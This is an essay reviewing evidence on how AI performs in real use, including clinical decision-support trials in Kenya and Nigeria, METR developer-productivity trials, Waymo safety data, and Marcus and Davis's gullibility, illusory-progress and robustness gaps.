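Trained clinicians might benefit more from a language model than the public does. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but can disregard it.

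In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) wanted to close the "chasm between model capabilities and real-world implementation", a phrase close to Keane and Topol's 2018 definition of the AI chasm. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of these visits without knowing who had used the software, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

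The benefit depended on management as well as the model. In the first month, clinicians often ignored the red signals, and the fall in treatment errors was small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed staff to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how they compared with one another. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from 35–40% to 20%. The extra care made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes using AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

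Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients went elsewhere for more treatment was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

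A more rigorous test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately at the same clinics, and only about 1% of patients were lost to follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. The adjusted result leaned in favour of the AI, but was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial did not demonstrate a benefit, though a small one is quite possible.

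The odds that a reviewer would judge the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult as without it, but the researchers detected no improvement in prescribing for fever or malaria, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. This may be because clinicians did not use the advice enough. Experts rated 92% of a sample of red alerts as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and ignored 23.2%. In MASAI, by contrast, the software's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so it changed the work whether or not the radiologists took its advice.

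There was also little room for improvement, because 98% of control patients had no treatment failure. The software cost four cents per patient, and clinicians using it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, so it may still be worth having.

GPT-4o was about two years old when these results appeared. A newer model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, and Agweyu and colleagues expect later versions to reason better. But a better model would not by itself make clinicians act on good alerts, or make much difference to patients who would have recovered anyway.

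### Better notes or better care

Reviewers who read only the notes can't easily tell whether the AI improved the care or just the writing. By the end of the first Penda study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Doctors who reviewed the notes found a 13% fall in treatment errors, while another language model, GPT-4.1, found a 22% fall. Korom and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have found a larger fall because a language model had also checked the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

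*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked health workers' care plans against a doctor's own examination of the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025, health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model from that period or earlier. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who had never met the patients also reviewed the notes for 59 of them.

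For those 59 patients, the academic reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. In the main sample of 450 patients, these doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's help changed this by less than one point. The health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

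The on-site doctors may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The 59 cases were also a selected group with unusually serious or disputed errors. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that a drop in errors in the notes, like the one at Penda, means an equally large improvement in care.

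### How many tools have had a fair trial

Other kinds of medical AI often disappoint in trials too. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) discusses a 2021 review by Zhou and colleagues of 65 randomised trials of AI prediction tools. In nearly 40% of the trials, the tool was no better for patients than usual care. Most of the tools had looked accurate in validation, with a median AUC of 0.83.

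The other 60% is less encouraging than it sounds, because the main outcomes in these trials were mostly specific clinical tasks, such as finding precancerous growths during a bowel examination. Such outcomes can be far from what a patient experiences. For example, one tool prompted serious-illness conversations by predicting which people with cancer were likely to die within 180 days. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* reports that these conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, but hospice enrolment and hospital care at the end of life did not change. Fewer dying patients received cancer drugs (7.5%, down from 10.4%), which may well have spared some of them suffering. Hospice data were missing for 40% of the patients concerned, so the researchers could have missed an effect on enrolment.

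Trials are even scarcer for language models. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that 19 of 1,048 real-world studies, less than 2%, were randomised trials. The count probably comes from *LLM-Assisted Systematic Review of Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, by Seas and colleagues, which is cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

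Marwaha and Kvedar argue that researchers should also use routine health records to monitor AI tools, because trials are slow and expensive. Such monitoring helps to spot problems, but it raises the same doubts about cause as the TREWS study. Randomising access to the software and following patients through their routine records would avoid much of that difficulty. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled. Penda alone handles about 400,000 visits a year. Switching AI Consult on for a random half of its clinicians is easy, but getting each patient's consent and finding out what happened to them afterwards is expensive.

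## Marcus and Davis's three gaps against later evidence

The health workers in Kano believed AI had helped them much more than the doctors who examined the same patients could detect. Marcus and Davis had this kind of error in mind in 2019. AI has changed a great deal since then, but people still make the mistakes that all three of their gaps describe, though the examples from 2025 and 2026 are less one-sided than those in the book.

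### From ELIZA to LaMDA

Half a century before Marcus and Davis's book appeared, people were already crediting machines with understanding they lacked, a tendency the two call the gullibility gap. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence back into a question, or used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" if it found none. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in Junkee's *No, Google’s Chatbot Isn’t Sentient, We’re Just Idiots*, that very short exposures to the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

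In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the safety of the language model LaMDA, publicly claimed that it was sentient. In *Nonsense on Stilts*, Marcus called this a case of the gullibility gap and compared it to seeing Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun. LaMDA predicted which words fit a given context, so it could write about friends and family without having any. Fortune (2022) reported that other experts also rejected the claim. Lemoine later said that no scientific framework existed for determining whether LaMDA was sentient.

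Marcus also doubted that LaMDA and its "cousins", such as GPT-3, would play any important role in the future of AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on a successor to GPT-3, came out less than six months later. His view of LaMDA's feelings was well founded, but it gave him little evidence about how useful such models would become.

Telling a program from a person has since become much harder. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when it had been told to play a shy young internet user, and 36% of the time without that role. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o without a role (21%). GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA in other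 respects, so a program's ability to pass for human is a poor guide to what else it can do.

Whether a machine understands what it writes is a separate question from whether its answer is right. A radiologist who wrongly thinks the software in MASAI knows what cancer is might still be right to take its risk scores seriously. People can also know that a chatbot predicts words and still believe its wrong answers. Participants in the British chatbot study struggled to judge whether the chatbot's answers were right.

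The gullibility gap does not cover the opposite error, trusting a machine too little. In Nairobi, clinicians often disregarded sound advice from AI Consult. For a patient, the clinician's ability to tell good advice from bad matters more than the clinician's views on whether machines understand. Machine understanding matters mainly as a clue to how the machine will behave on cases unlike those in its training data.

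### Watson goes from *Jeopardy!* to cancer

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the greatest *Jeopardy!* champions. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis later classed this with the game-playing feats they considered "astonishing but basically frivolous". IBM saw the win as the start of a business in medicine.

A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, usually one already written down somewhere. An oncologist has to work out what is wrong with a particular patient from untidy notes, and the published trials may not settle which treatment is best. IBM therefore inferred progress on a hard problem from success on an easier one, which is the illusory progress gap.

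MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then put it on hold in 2016 without using it in routine care. University auditors found that the pilot system did not work with the hospital's new Epic records software. They examined contracts and spending and gave no opinion on the quality of the system's advice.

In another IBM product, Watson for Oncology, the advice itself had problems. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained the system largely on invented cases. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. For an invented patient, a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the system had suggested a drug that carries a warning against use in patients with severe bleeding.

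Watson for Oncology had better results in a study of 638 breast cancer cases at an Indian hospital, where the specialists' choice was among the treatments it recommended or considered acceptable in 93% of cases. But when the system agrees with the doctors, it does not change what happens to their patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

Watson combined search, statistics and hand-written rules, and was not mainly a deep learning system. Its failure in medicine supports what Marcus and Davis said about illusory progress, but it is not evidence for their view that deep learning is the wrong approach.

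### Programmers who thought they were faster

Benchmarks can create the same illusion. For example, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems, or their solutions, during training.

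Even a new benchmark problem is usually self-contained, and a computer can mark the answer. Work on a large, established project is messier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested how AI affects such work in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

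The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers were judging a tool they had just used rather than extrapolating from an easier task, so this is not quite illusory progress. But economists and machine-learning specialists whom METR consulted also expected AI to save time, by nearly 40%.

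In August 2025, METR began a second trial that used newer tools and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

The trial probably understated the benefit, because the developers who valued AI most did not want to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

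Surveys give much larger numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. After the 2025 result, a threefold speed-up needs better support than people's own impressions. But when developers refuse to work without a tool even for pay, that is some evidence of its value.

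### Harder problems that AI did solve

In their InfoQ interview, Marcus and Davis said that AI "can't read a book or watch a movie and understand what is going on". They had evidence from August 2019, when they asked Google Talk to Books, a search tool, where Harry Potter met Hermione Granger. Only one of the 20 passages it returned mentioned Hermione, and none answered the question.

Five years later, Google's Gemini 1.5 could process all of *Les Misérables* and find a scene in it from a rough drawing, and could find details in a 45-minute silent film. Google chose those demonstrations, but language models now routinely answer questions about whole books. Marcus and Davis could reply that this is still not understanding, and Mitchell notes that models also write confident summaries of books that do not exist. However, Marcus and Davis used failed questions as evidence that machines did not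 understand, so correct answers must be some evidence that they do.

Mathematics is a more serious problem for their argument. In 2024, a sceptic could reasonably have said that competition problems were weak evidence of whether AI could do research, because they have known answers and take a few hours. Scores on harder benchmarks then rose quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

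That same month OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites work on both problems as examples of what the latest models can do.

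Dismissing the benchmarks as illusory progress would therefore have been a mistake, because success on easy mathematics did carry over to hard mathematics. The illusory progress gap gives no way to tell when this will happen.

The speed of feedback probably explains some of the difference. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Doctors can't try a thousand treatments on one cancer patient, and it may take years to learn whether one worked. Programming is between the two, because automatic tests can show that code runs but not that a project's maintainers will want it.

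### Driverless cars since 2019

Driverless cars were an example of the robustness gap, the belief that a system that works some of the time can soon be made to work all the time. In 2019, after years of missed deadlines for driverless cars, Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that the cars were "perhaps a decade or so away".

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it was giving 1,528,823 driverless rides a month in California alone, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The forecast of a decade was too pessimistic if "self-driving cars" meant a taxi service in certain cities, but it may prove too optimistic if the term meant cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, which nobody has built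 yet.

Waymo's driverless cars had a good safety record over the 271.3 million miles they had covered by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The first figure amounts to about three serious crashes instead of 58.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American insurers' road safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers excluded incidents that a human driver would probably not have reported to the police, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers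 and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample there was small.

The averages leave out some of the situations in which the cars have recently failed. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates that exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary American traffic would have only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

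On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways because its cars kept driving into active construction zones. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered one closed section of Highway 101. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo restricted its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed the problem. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

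People drive into roadworks too, and without a human rate for this mistake it is hard to say how much worse the cars are. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, which may be why three of them entered one closure. Waymo's driverless cars are considerably safer than human drivers on city streets, but they are not dependable everywhere. Getting this far took 17 years, with trials on closed courses and gradual expansion from city to city, which fits Marcus and Davis's warning.

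### How a high average can hide unreliability

Marcus and Davis also gave examples of systems that failed when the input barely changed. In August 2019, Google Translate correctly translated into French a sentence about an electrician who had come to fix the telephone and who "works on Sunday". It got the sentence wrong when they replaced "electrician" with "engineer" or put the whole sentence in brackets.

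*Humanity's First Exam*, which researchers at Google published in November 2026, turns this kind of check into a systematic test. It has 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

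For example, two models could each answer 97% of questions correctly. Model A always fails the same three questions in every hundred and never fails the others. Model B has a 3% chance of error on any question, each time it is asked.

| Tries at each question | Questions A gets right every time | Questions B gets right every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 89% |
| 20 | 97% | 54% |
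| 100 | 97% | 5% |

An ordinary benchmark gives the two models the same score, but they need different precautions. Users can learn which questions A gets wrong and give those to a person, but asking A the same question three times would not help. B has no fixed set of questions it gets wrong, so users can't do the same with it, but asking it three times and taking the majority answer would cut its errors from 3% to about 0.3%.

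The best models' failures on the exam look more like B's. When one success in several attempts was enough to pass a question, all five scored 100%, so they had the ability but did not use it every time. Other tests have found failures like A's. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models each tried 2,876 questions three times, and no model solved 461 of them (16%) in any attempt. On counting, accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

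Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. The exam therefore concentrates on weak spots, and the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. A model may therefore be more dependable for drafting letters than the exam suggests, but its readings of charts or photographs warrant more checking.

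### The forecast about deep learning

Marcus and Davis also predicted that deep learning would not lead to human-level AI. They told InfoQ that machines would need some built-in knowledge of time, space and causality, and the ability to reason explicitly about concepts. Evidence for the three gaps does not necessarily support this prediction, because people could misjudge AI in all three ways even if deep learning did lead to human-level AI.

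In *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis*, Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, criticised the first and longer part of the book, which covers the technology. Researchers like him had themselves found many of the failures it described and were already trying to fix them. Marcus and Davis found others by trying out products by hand, and Cho was uneasy about basing a scientific argument on a few chosen examples. He also found no clear way to test their proposed alternative, which they described with many phrases like "seems to" and "will need to". Cho had only read the book quickly on a flight. He still thought it was a good introduction for people outside the field.

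Later work has largely answered the complaint that the examples were hand-picked, since tests like *Humanity's First Exam* find the same kind of inconsistency across hundreds of questions. The complaint about testability is harder to answer because Marcus and Davis did not define human-level AI precisely enough for anyone to say which result would prove them wrong.

Experts still disagree about how far the current approach can go. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that a model must learn about the world to predict text well. But he has also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. His claim is narrower than Marcus and Davis's, because neural networks can also learn from images or from the results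 of their own actions.

Marcus defended the forecast in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), arguing that these language models improved when they could write and run computer code, which follows explicit symbolic rules. In his view, the industry was quietly adopting the hybrid of neural networks and symbols that he had long recommended.

He could say the same about the computer-checked mathematics of 2026, because a proof checker is a symbolic program. But a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and neural networks still have to produce the ideas. It also lacks the built-in knowledge of time, space and causality that Marcus and Davis thought necessary. Neural networks with fairly simple tools have gone much further than the book led readers to expect.
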